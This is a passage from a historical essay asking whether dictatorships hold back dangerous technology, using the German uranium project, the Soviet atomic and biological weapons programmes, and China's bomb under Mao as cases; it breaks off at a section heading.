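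Walker explains the decision as a reasoned judgement. The officials who reviewed the project concluded that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to influence the war, and he thinks they were right.

The dates support him. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942 to its first bombs. If Germany had started in June 1942 and gone just as fast, it would have had a bomb in the summer of 1945, after its surrender. It would probably have been much slower, because its economy was less than half the size of America's and Allied aircraft were bombing it. The electricity for one enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly $8 million, more than the whole German project cost at the official exchange rate.

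Popp and colleagues agree that a uranium bomb was out of reach. They think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had started a concerted effort by about the middle of 1940, though even then the odds were poor. In the summer of 1940 Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for such a weapon. The American government was not spending much either. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, its defence research agency had awarded only about $300,000 in contracts for work on fission and isotope separation. A democracy in Germany's position could easily have made the same choice.

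Wartime scarcity is harder to separate from the regime. Germany was short of coal, oil, steel and foreign currency partly because Hitler rearmed so fast and then attacked several richer or larger countries. A ruler accountable to voters or a parliament might have avoided that war, but this would be evidence about who starts wars and little evidence about whether dictatorships can run a weapons project.

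### Did the scientists try?

Walker and his critics agree that the Nazi state never attempted an industrial bomb programme, but they disagree about the scientists. Walker thinks the scientists did as much as they could with the materials and resources they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, and say that nobody ever started a German bomb project, so there was none that could have failed.

*The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) relies mainly on an army report of February 1942, which summarised about 140 secret papers. The report's introduction and conclusion praised the possibility of a plutonium explosive, but its technical chapters described no work on plutonium. Popp and de Klerk also found no work on bomb design. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation in open journals during the war, which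 suggests that they had time to spare.

Scholars also disagree about how well Heisenberg understood the bomb. In a letter to *Nature*, *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, the historian Paul Lawrence Rose said Heisenberg had calculated that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, when it actually needed tens of kilograms. Rose accused Walker of hiding the mistake from readers. Walker has argued that nobody in Britain or the United States fully understood bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's book, rejects the comparison because Allied reports had by then covered the amount of material, the size of the explosion and the danger of premature detonation. Reed adds that the argument is largely beside the point, since a bomb requires far more than that one calculation.

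If the scientists held back, the regime may have been the reason. Popp and colleagues say physicists may have wanted to keep their distance from a dangerous and brutal government, but that nobody can know. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939-1945. Myths and Facts* (2016), which defends Heisenberg, says he welcomed the outcome of 1942 because it spared him from joining a large bomb project or risking his life by refusing. Such reluctance would fit Hymans's theory that bomb projects need motivated scientists.

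Heisenberg and his colleagues had good reason after the war to say they had been reluctant, but Walker argues that their conduct at the time does not support this claim. He thinks Heisenberg was hoping to learn how far the Americans had got when he visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941. The evidence that fear or distaste slowed the project is therefore weak, though not worthless.

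### The graphite measurement

For decades people blamed the German project's failure to build a working reactor on a single laboratory mistake. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two practical choices were graphite, which is cheap, and heavy water, which is rare. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured how many neutrons German graphite absorbed and concluded that it would not work. The Germans relied on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, while Fermi built the first working reactor with graphite. After the war Heisenberg said that air left between the graphite blocks had made Bothe's measurement wrong.

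*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) repeats Bothe's calculation with modern data and a computer simulation. Bothe had reported an absorption of 9.2 millibarns for his graphite, where lower is better. The corrected value is 7.7, compared with a corrected value of 4.1 for the graphite in Fermi's reactor. Most of Bothe's error came from a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which Fermi also used. The air gaps made no noticeable difference.

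Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity, mostly boron, as the American material. The American advantage came from petroleum coke, a raw material for graphite that is made from oil. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists learned that a small Pennsylvania company was using an exceptionally pure form of it. Germany imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, then had to rely increasingly on coke made from coal. In 2020 Reed called Bothe's measurement an experimental error, but in a 2026 article with Popp and de Klerk he accepted that Bothe was right about German graphite.

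The mistake, to the extent that it was one, had little to do with dictatorship. Fermi's group in New York ran into the same puzzle within two weeks of Bothe. When they burned graphite to test the ash, much of the boron seemed to be missing. Szilard guessed correctly that it had escaped as vapour, and he kept pressing the manufacturers about boron after they had told him the research was not worth doing. In Germany Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron that April, but Bothe apparently never heard of the result directly. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them. This secrecy hampered the Germans, but the Manhattan Project was also highly secretive.

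The Americans also solved the supply problem by command, about as directly as a dictatorship could have. Once they had a promising sample, the government took over the production capacity of the largest graphite company within a week and gave its own order priority over all others.

### Rival offices

Germany started two uranium projects in April 1939. One group of physicists wrote to the education ministry, which passed the matter to Abraham Esau, a Nazi supporter who ran the physics section of the Reich Research Council. Another group wrote to the War Office. When war broke out, the army ordered Esau to stop and took his uranium. It then put its own man, Kurt Diebner, in charge of the physics institute in Berlin, although the staff there wanted Heisenberg.

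Diebner and Heisenberg ran separate reactor groups from then on. Esau returned in 1942 when the army gave up control, but he had little real power and lost the job to Walther Gerlach, a Munich physicist, at the start of 1944. Gerlach demanded absolute authority over the money but let the two groups work separately until almost the end of the war. Uranium and heavy water were scarce, so dividing them between two teams was a serious waste.

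The officials above the scientists also had reason to be careful. Karl Becker, a trained chemist who headed the army's weapons office, had brought the uranium research under its control. He killed himself in April 1940 after the high command accused his office of failing to supply enough ammunition. His successor, Emil Leeb, was a career soldier with no background in science who mainly wanted to keep politicians from interfering with the office. Two months after Becker's death, an American paper gave physicists everywhere a strong hint that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, but the army under Leeb did nothing with it.

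The American project also started poorly. Its first committee moved slowly, and scientists complained. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, responded by asking the National Academy of Sciences for independent reviews, and received three reports in 1941. The last described how a bomb would work, what it would cost and how long it would take, and Roosevelt approved its recommendations. The German army reviewed its uranium project itself, and nobody with Bush's independence pressed it to reconsider.

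Nazi officials often had overlapping responsibilities and competed for the favour of the men above them, which is probably the best evidence in the German case that dictatorship made the project worse. This was more a feature of the Nazi regime than of dictatorships in general, since a dictator can equally well put one man in charge and punish anyone who obstructs him. In his review of Walker's book, Reed concludes that politics, ideology and personal hostility ruined what could have been a technically more successful programme, though the chance of a bomb was always remote. A better-run project might have produced a working reactor, but still no weapon before the war ended.

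### The V-2 rocket

The same regime did complete one very expensive and advanced weapon, the V-2, which was the first long-range ballistic missile. Germany began firing it at London and other cities in September 1944. Popp and colleagues put its cost at 2 billion marks, about 200 times the budget of the uranium project. Relative to the size of each economy, the V-2 cost Germany about as much as the Manhattan Project cost the United States. Popp and colleagues also report that Speer committed to the rocket only after concluding, in June 1942, that a bomb was hopeless.

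At the 1940 exchange rate, the V-2 cost twice as much as Hanford, the American plutonium works, so the Nazi state could fund a very large project when its leaders wanted one. It could also find the labour. Some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the V-2, and about 20,000 of them died. Popp and colleagues assume that a German plutonium programme would also have used prisoners, without adequate protection from radiation. Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had feared this because ignoring safety would have saved time.

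The V-2 shows that a dictatorship can manage a large and difficult technical project, but it doesn't settle whether one can do so when the project depends on new science. The rocket's engineers had worked for the army since the early 1930s and could improve a known technology step by step, learning from each launch what to fix next. When rockets kept exploding as they fell back through the atmosphere, the engineers packed glass wool around the warhead, and about 70 per cent then reached the ground intact. A bomb project would have had to spend most of its money before anyone knew whether the weapon worked.

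The finished rocket was a poor return on the investment. It carried about a tonne of explosive and could not reliably hit a target smaller than a city. By most estimates, it killed fewer people than died in the camp whose prisoners built it.

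## The Soviet bomb under Stalin

The Soviet bomb is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that dictatorship holds back dangerous technology. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, although the Second World War had killed 26 or 27 million of its people and devastated the west of the country. Stalin had also shot or imprisoned many of its scientists and engineers in the 1930s, and he put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run his secret police, in charge of the bomb project.

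### Soviet physics before Hiroshima

Stalin's project began with good physicists. The Stanford historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, says in *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that most of the key scientists came from Leningrad, many from an institute there headed by Abram Ioffe. They included Igor Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific head, and Yulii Khariton, who ran its weapons laboratory.

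In 1941 Khariton and a colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235. They started from a paper by Peierls, who also drew on it for the memorandum he wrote with Frisch in Birmingham. Germany invaded before they could publish. German physicists never did this calculation, but dictatorship was probably not much of the reason, since Soviet physicists did it under Stalin.

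In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London obtained the British committee's report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the Soviet government did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Beria suspected a trap because the material from his British spies seemed too good to be true. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, but it stayed small. The Atomic Heritage Foundation puts the wartime effort at about twenty physicists and a few staff. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were still asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Until Hiroshima, Stalin treated the bomb as a subject for research, much as Hitler's officials had.

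### The order of August 1945

Stalin changed course two weeks after Hiroshima. On 20 August he signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that set up a Special Committee of nine men under Beria. They included Georgy Malenkov, a senior party leader, and Nikolai Voznesensky, who headed the state planning agency. Boris Vannikov, who had spent part of 1941 in one of Beria's prisons, gave up his post as munitions commissar to manage the new atomic industry. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were the only scientists on the committee, but scientists held eight of the eleven seats on a technical council beneath it.

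The order freed the project from most of the controls that slowed other Soviet industries. The committee had its own account at the State Bank, and its institutes did not have to register their staff with finance officials. The committee had ten days to propose which laboratories and factories it would take over. No outside body or person had "any right whatsoever to interfere" in the work, or to ask for information about it, without special permission from Stalin's defence committee. Beria also took charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic weapons.

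During the war, German physicists had divided scarce uranium between rival groups. Under the Soviet order, nobody could set up a rival project or withhold supplies from the official one. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and not to worry about expense. Internal documents called the bomb "Problem Number One". The harvest failed later that year, and the famine that followed killed about a million people, but the project kept its priority.

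Even so, the project missed its own deadline. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they would miss the date. American analysts expected the project to take much longer than it did. According to a study the CIA published, they named mid-1953 as the most probable date and repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

### Workers, prisoners and uranium

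Official Soviet figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, put the workforce at more than 600,000:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | More than 100,000 |
| Construction | More than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium works and other sites | About 100,000 |

These figures are fairly good evidence of the project's size in 1951. They probably overstate the workforce that built the first bomb, because by 1951 the government was also building a second set of plants in Siberia. An American intelligence estimate from 1950 put the workforce at 330,000 to 460,000.

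There is no equally reliable figure for the cost. The accounts were secret even from most of the government, planners set the prices, and many of the workers were prisoners. Any total in dollars is therefore mostly guesswork, and the number of workers gives a better idea of the burden.

Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, used archives and letters from survivors to trace the prison labour. Zhores Medvedev was a Soviet biologist who lived in exile in London. His figures for the main sites of the first years are:

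| Site | Purpose | Prisoners | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk-40, in the Urals | Plutonium | 20,376 | End of 1947 |
| Arzamas-16, east of Moscow | Bomb design | More than 10,000 | End of 1947 |
| Sverdlovsk-44, in the Urals | Uranium enrichment | 10,000 | Around August 1949 |
| Combine No. 6, in Central Asia | Uranium mining | 7,210 | 1950 |

Nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war also worked in the East German and Czechoslovak mines in 1948. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* cites an estimate from CIA documents of about 60,000 Soviet convicts at Chelyabinsk-40, three times Medvedev's figure for 1947. Medvedev's figure is safer to use because it comes from camp records. But the distinction between prisoners and other workers was not clear. Many men in the army construction battalions had survived German prison camps, and one of them recalled that conditions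 in the battalions differed little from those of the convicts.

Uranium supply was the greatest worry. At first, donkeys carried the Central Asian ore along mountain paths, about 75 to 100 kilograms at a time. People would not volunteer to work in the mines, and by the end of 1944 the uranium industry employed only 500 people. Stalin then handed it to Beria's police, who sent prisoners and deported Crimean Tatars. Output rose quickly, but in 1947 the Central Asian mines yielded enough ore for only about 25 tonnes of metal, while the first plutonium reactor needed about 150.

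Most of the reactor's first load came from captured German stocks and from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Khariton had gone to Germany after the victory and helped find 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. Khariton said Kurchatov thought this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The Soviet Union overcame its most serious material shortage partly by conquest, which few dictators since have been able to do.

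Forced labour allowed Stalin to build in remote parts of a ruined country without having to attract workers, but it was no faster than paid labour. American construction workers, who could quit and often did, finished the first Hanford reactor in less than a year and a half, while Soviet prisoners and soldiers took about two years to build theirs. This comparison casts some doubt on Medvedev's view that the prison camps did more than the scientists or the spies to speed up the project.

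The leaders also saved time by accepting injuries. In January 1949 corrosion shut down the plutonium reactor after only a few months. Beria, Kurchatov and two other leaders could have discarded the fuel safely, but they had too little uranium to replace it, so they chose to recover it. Staff and thousands of prisoners spent 39 days removing and sorting some 39,000 pieces by hand, and Kurchatov took part. Nobody knows how many of the prisoners died. Doctors at the plant diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 employees while plutonium production was starting up, a count that excludes prisoners and soldiers. The plant also poured waste into the River Techa, which exposed about 124,000 people downstream to radiation.

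*History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway 2004), a review of a book by a veteran of the project, also links the harm to workers and the environment to haste. Hanford contaminated its surroundings in secret too, so a democracy might not have behaved well either. But it would have found it much harder to hide the casualties or to hold prisoners who had finished their sentences. To protect the secret, Stalin's officials shipped many of these prisoners to mines in the far north-east, where more than 10,000 people from the weapons sites were working under guard at the start of 1952.

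### Scientists under Beria

The project's scientists lived much better than the people around them. At the meeting in January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov that the state could surely afford comfortable lives, country houses and cars for several thousand of them. After the test, he gave the leading scientists money, houses and the title of Hero of Socialist Labour. One recipient was Nikolaus Riehl, a German who had helped make the uranium metal.

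Kurchatov had broader authority than any single scientist in the Manhattan Project, since he advised on enrichment, plutonium and the bomb itself. But Beria placed a police representative in every plant, and colleagues wrote denunciations. One representative told Khariton over dinner that he received many letters about him but did not believe them. Khariton was an easy target because he was Jewish, had taken his doctorate at Cambridge, and had a mother living in Jerusalem. A personnel report complained that he cared too much about qualifications and too little about politics when hiring, but he kept his job until 1992.

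Beria protected the scientists as long as they were useful. When party inspectors targeted Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory who had openly defended genetics, Khariton told Beria that the project needed him. Beria asked whether Altshuler was really necessary, then left him alone. Physicists could also decline to join, as Andrei Sakharov did more than once before he was drawn into work on the hydrogen bomb.

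Beria never quite believed what the scientists told him. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure that it was running. He once asked how he could know that a piece of plutonium was plutonium. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion three years earlier whether this one had looked the same. A story went round that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed and then used it to award the medals, so that the men he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labor. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story conveys how the scientists saw their position.

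Kapitsa, the best known of them abroad, soon fell out with Beria. Late in 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. He asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, and left the committee. He had also argued for a cheaper Soviet route to the bomb instead of following the Americans. On 17 August 1946 the government removed him as director of his institute. Nuremberg.media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) says that he was under house arrest, and that the terms were mild because Stalin interceded. He spent the following years at his country house, where he continued his experiments.

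The project therefore lost a first-rate physicist because he criticised its chief. It could do without him because it had many others and was following a route the Americans had already shown to work.

### What the spies supplied

Soviet intelligence gave Kurchatov proof that a bomb was possible and a design for one. He first saw the British report in late 1942 and wrote that a bomb was more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist at Los Alamos, later sent a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. He also warned of a property of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have discovered because they had no samples. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

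Only a few people knew where the information came from. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff, so he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many who had worked on the bomb learned the source around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, and found it painful.

Some of the help came from an official history of the Manhattan Project, known as the Smyth Report, which the American government released to the public in August 1945. A Soviet publisher soon issued a translation. The report left out the bomb's design but described the methods for making fissile material, including some that had worked poorly. The Soviet government also brought in roughly 200 Germans to work on enrichment and related tasks.

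In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. This is an informed guess, and the true figure may be lower, because information about the design could not shorten delays caused by a shortage of uranium, and spies could not make the plants work. Even with the intelligence, the enrichment plant had so much trouble that it produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

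Espionage also reduced the number of choices that could go wrong. The Manhattan Project had to pursue several designs and methods because nobody knew which would succeed. Kurchatov's teams also tried several methods of making fissile material, but they could settle on a bomb design that had already been tested. Beria, who could not judge his scientists' work himself, used the stolen documents to check it.

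The first test is therefore poor evidence that a dictatorship can invent such a weapon, but the hydrogen bomb is better evidence. Sakharov proposed his own design in 1948, and Holloway knows of no sign that intelligence played a part in it. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, with a force equal to about 400,000 tonnes of TNT, and tested a far more powerful type in November 1955. Shortly before the second test, Kurchatov and others told the party leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, which suggests that the Soviet scientists had not taken it from the Americans. The United States had tested a hydrogen device in 1952, so the Soviet scientists were about three years behind.

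Soviet scientists were capable of original work, but their leaders waited for the Americans to act before funding it. In the summer of 1949, scientists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, and Beria did nothing. He asked for draft orders only after President Truman announced early in 1950 that the United States would develop one, and Stalin signed them within weeks. The Soviet government had now twice made a new weapon an urgent priority only after learning that the United States had built it or planned to. By the time of the 1955 test, Stalin was dead and his successors had executed Beria.

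### Why physics survived and genetics did not

While the Soviet government was building the bomb, it also suppressed genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected the field and promised quick improvements in crops. Nikolai Vavilov, who led the geneticists, died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, with Stalin's approval, Lysenko declared victory at a session of the agricultural academy. Universities then dismissed geneticists, and laboratories closed. Genetics did not recover its standing until after 1964.

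Physics seemed likely to be next. Critics, many of them lesser physicists at Moscow University, accused leading physicists at the Academy of Sciences of "idealism" for accepting relativity and quantum mechanics. As the campaign went on, the critics increasingly accused the Academy physicists of bowing to foreign science. Officials planned a national conference of physicists for March 1949, then cancelled it a few days before it was due to open.

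In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway connects the cancellation to the atomic project. By one account, Beria asked Kurchatov whether the two theories were idealist, and Kurchatov replied that anyone who rejected them would have to give up the bomb as well. By another, several physicists asked Beria to stop the conference, and Stalin agreed, saying, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." The physicist Lev Landau is supposed to have called this the first successful case of nuclear deterrence.

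These stories fit the timing, since the test was five months away, but they come from recollections recorded or passed on many years later. Physicists also had reasons to remember the period in a flattering way. Nikolai Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist, was president of the Academy of Sciences under Stalin, and Kojevnikov (1996) describes a deliberate effort by scientists to present both brothers as heroes.

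Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian of Soviet science, also disputes that genetics was typical. *Games of Stalinist Democracy* (Kojevnikov, 2020) compares the ideological debates that the party encouraged in many subjects between 1947 and 1952. He argues that the party had transferred its own rituals of public criticism to the universities. The debates followed fixed rules but often had no predetermined result, and scholars used them to pursue old quarrels. In linguistics, Stalin's intervention silenced the field's equivalent of Lysenko and restored a conventional approach. Even Lysenko nearly lost. In April 1948, four months before his triumph, the head of the party's science section criticised him for suppressing other schools of biology.

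Kojevnikov uses the same idea to explain why physics ended differently from biology. If he is right, the 1949 conference might not have led to a purge, and the bomb may have been only one reason physics escaped. Holloway's explanation is still plausible, because it would be odd if Beria had allowed an attack on his own experts just before the test.

But usefulness alone did not protect a science. The Soviet Union needed grain as badly as it needed the bomb, and geneticists could have helped to grow it. Stalin backed Lysenko anyway, because Lysenko promised faster results and a bad harvest always had other possible causes. A failed bomb test in Kazakhstan would have exposed bad physics immediately. A ruler who cannot judge science himself is therefore more likely to protect it when a single test will clearly show whether it works.

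### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union later built the largest known biological weapons programme despite the damage to genetics. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), drawing on interviews with people who had worked in it. The military had studied such weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership that modern molecular biology had military uses. The government expanded the work just after signing the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

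Much of the expansion went into Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories founded in the 1970s. It appeared to be a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. The defence ministry kept its own laboratories, and institutes of the Academy and of the health and agriculture ministries also took part. By common estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. These estimates depend heavily on the memories of former officials, and Russia has not opened the archives that could confirm them.

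In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The plant belonged to the defence ministry, not Biopreparat. The authorities blamed infected meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief at the time, admitted that the military was responsible.

Lysenko probably delayed this programme by many years because he had suppressed the science it needed. To that extent, Soviet biology supports the claim that dictatorship holds back dangerous technology. But the regime later used military secrecy and money to rebuild the field. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that the weapons added nothing to the country's security. A government open to public criticism might have abandoned them sooner, as the United States had abandoned its own in 1969.

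### Fuhrmann and Hymans on the Soviet exception

Hymans expects leaders in states with strong, rule-bound institutions to respect their scientists' independence, which helps a bomb project succeed. In the roundtable of McAllister and colleagues, Fuhrmann accepts that such independence helped the Soviet project, but not that institutions explain that independence. Hymans himself says the Soviet elite left the project's scientists alone enough for them to succeed, yet Fuhrmann considers the Soviet state neo-patrimonial rather than rule-bound. Fuhrmann finds a smaller mismatch in the United States, which ran the most efficient project but scores lower for government capacity than Britain, France, Israel and South Africa.

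Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny". He argued that they create strong tendencies in how leaders manage a project, but that unusual people or circumstances can cancel or worsen those tendencies. He defended this with examples from China and Iraq and did not discuss the Soviet Union by name. Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, concluded that neo-patrimonial rule was a necessary but insufficient condition for failure, and Hymans called this a good summary of what he had been trying to prove.

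The Soviet case fits this reply reasonably well. Kurchatov was an unusual manager whom both Beria and the physicists trusted, and Hiroshima was an unusual circumstance. Kampani himself suggests that neo-patrimonial states are more likely to succeed if they can draw on existing professional institutions. This may fit even better, since Soviet physics had had such institutions since the 1920s. Fuhrmann would add the leader's determination, which he thinks Hymans dismisses too quickly. Stalin wanted the bomb more than almost anything else, and his order of August 1945 brought the project supplies.

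Hymans's answer makes his theory more realistic but harder to test, because it would be easy to find an exceptional person in a project that worked and overlook an equally able one in a project that failed. Soviet scientists also lacked the independence that he recommends. They had ample resources and largely chose their own methods, but they worked with a police representative in every plant and feared what would happen if the test failed. Many also believed in the work. Sakharov wrote that he and his colleagues thought the country needed a deterrent, and that the world would be safer with more than one nuclear power. That conviction, which Stalin could not have ordered, may have motivated them as much as fear did.

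## China's bomb under Mao

Stalin's bomb project could draw on hundreds of thousands of engineers and on physics institutes that dated from the 1920s. China had few of either when its leaders decided to build a bomb in 1955. Most Chinese adults could not read, and the country had recently fought a damaging war in Korea. Yet it tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. This record is evidence against the idea that poor mass education stops dictatorships from building such weapons.

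### Literacy and scientists

By most estimates, about four in five Chinese people were illiterate when the Communists took power in 1949. In 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test, the census still counted 233 million people aged 13 or over who could not read, roughly half of that age group. Only one person in 240 had a university-level education, but in a population of about 690 million that came to nearly 2.9 million people, enough to staff a very large project.

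Senior scientists were much scarcer. In January 1956 the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, estimated that China had about 100,000 senior intellectuals in all fields, and complained that a lack of technical experts was holding up economic and defence work. The country's only institute for nuclear physics had about 37 scientific staff in 1951, 90 at the end of 1954 and 550 at the end of 1957 (Zuoyue Wang, *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, 2010). About 20 of the 550 were senior researchers.

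Nearly all the leading figures had trained abroad:

| Scientist | Training abroad | Work in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qian Sanqiang | Paris, with Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Directed the nuclear physics institute |
| Wang Ganchang | Berlin, with Lise Meitner | A chief architect of the bomb |
| Peng Huanwu | Edinburgh, with Max Born | Theoretical physics |
| Deng Jiaxian | Purdue University, Indiana | Led the early work on bomb design |
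| Zhao Zhongyao | California Institute of Technology | Built accelerators and trained nuclear physicists |
| Qian Xuesen | California Institute of Technology | Chief architect of the missile programme |

In 1999 the Chinese government gave medals to 23 scientists for their work on the bombs, the missiles and the first satellite. All but two had studied or worked abroad.

About 2,000 scientists returned to China between 1949 and 1956. The Chinese Academy of Sciences recruited 129 of them, and 109 rose to senior posts, filling a quarter of all such posts in the academy. Wang attributes their return to patriotism. After the Korean War began, the United States forbade some 5,000 Chinese students to go home, though many got there through other countries. It also detained Qian Xuesen as a suspected Communist. It let him leave in 1955, and China then started a missile programme, largely because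 he was available to run it.

Mass illiteracy therefore did not prevent a Chinese bomb, which is strong evidence against the premise about education, at least for large countries. But Mao's best scientists had trained at universities in Europe and the United States, and a regime that nobody wanted to return to would have had far fewer of them. An important exception is Yu Min, who had studied only in China and did more than anyone else to work out the design of the hydrogen bomb.

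### The cost

In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that the project cost 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices up to the first test. That was about $4.1 billion at the official exchange rate, and slightly more than China's defence budgets for 1957 and 1958 combined. Adjusted for inflation, it was more than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, although official exchange rates are a poor guide to costs in a planned economy.

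The total was about a tenth of China's 1957 national output, or roughly 1 per cent a year over ten years, which even a poor country could afford if its rulers insisted. The burden on other military research was much heavier. Tong Zhao (2026) reports in *The Bomb is Back* that nuclear weapons took more than half of the defence research budget between 1965 and 1979.

### Soviet help and its withdrawal

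In 1953 President Eisenhower threatened to use nuclear weapons to end the Korean War, and he made a similar threat in 1954 when Mao shelled islands held by the Nationalists. That October Mao asked the visiting Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with a bomb. Khrushchev advised him against it, saying that China lacked the industry and the money and could rely on Soviet protection.

On 15 January 1955, scientists explained atomic energy to almost the whole Chinese leadership and showed them uranium samples from a newly discovered deposit. Mao decided to go ahead and said that China would succeed with or without Soviet help.

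Two days later the Soviet Union offered to help with peaceful nuclear research. According to a study from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the help included a research reactor, a particle accelerator, joint uranium mining and training for Chinese specialists. Mao intended from the start to base a weapons programme on this help. China had few other places to learn. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) points out that no scientists from the People's Republic attended the Geneva conferences of 1955 and 1958, where thousands of other scientists shared civilian nuclear research.

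Khrushchev became more generous in 1957, after Mao supported him against rivals who had tried to remove him. In October he promised China a sample atomic bomb and missiles. The following summer Soviet weapons designers lectured in Beijing on how a bomb was put together, and Soviet engineers helped with a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the north-west.

The Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb. In June 1959 it postponed delivery indefinitely, citing its talks with the United States and Britain about a nuclear test ban, and in 1960 it recalled all its advisers. Tong Zhao instead writes that Khrushchev withheld the bomb because Mao had alarmed him by saying that a nuclear war might be worth the deaths of half of humanity if socialism won. The Chinese named their project 596, after the year and month of the postponement.

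Publishers Weekly's review of Lewis and Xue's *China Builds the Bomb* says that Soviet help was critical at the start but that the Chinese did most of the work themselves. This is probably truer of the bomb's design than of its uranium. According to the project's own account, Chinese theorists repeated one long calculation nine times because it disagreed with a number from a Soviet lecture, then found that the lecturer had been wrong. But the uranium for the first test came from the Lanzhou plant, which used Soviet technology and equipment. Without that plant, China would probably have needed several more years.

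The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of what Chinese scientists could do alone. They tested one 32 months after their first atomic bomb, while the United States had taken more than seven years and the Soviet Union four. The Chinese knew such a weapon was possible, but they had no Soviet advisers and apparently no foreign design to copy.

### The project during the famine

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years by mobilising the whole population. It caused a famine that killed at least 30 million people, according to Tong Zhao. The party's July 1958 guidelines for the bomb, quoted in *China's Nuclear Programme*, had already stated that "any other projects for our country's reconstruction will have to take second place".

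Many officials wanted to stop or slow the project once the famine took hold. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of it, argued that it would improve China's ordinary weapons as well as deter a nuclear attack. He won because Mao supported him. Way and Weeks would expect a personalist dictator to make that choice. A government that needed the votes of starving farmers could hardly have continued the project.

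Money did not guarantee food for the project's staff. Nie wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the navy and several army regions for pork, fish, soya beans and seaweed, which he reserved for scientific and technical staff. But Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* mentions that experts at the most remote sites went hungry in hard times under Mao. Shijie Wei, a physicist who joined the project in 1964, after the famine had ended, later described salaries several times higher than those of other physicists and supplies of a tightly rationed liquor, though he did so in an autobiographical novel.

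The state staffed the project by ordering people to join it. When the Soviet advisers left, it moved Wang Ganchang, Peng Huanwu and other senior physicists into bomb work full time. More than a thousand scientists and technicians eventually transferred from the nuclear physics institute to the weapons institute. The academy founded a university in 1958 to train staff for the bomb and the missiles. By 1966 nearly half of the academy's scientists and engineers, 11,328 people, belonged to institutes under its office for advanced weapons and satellites.

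The main weapons site, Factory 221, stood on high grassland in Qinghai province. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Factory’ emerges from cloud of secrecy* reports that about 30,000 people were stationed there at the time of the first test and that most did not know what they were helping to make. The government had expelled the herders who lived on the land. The Independent cites an account in which hundreds of them died on the journey after guards beat and abused them.

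### Nie Rongzhen and the party factions

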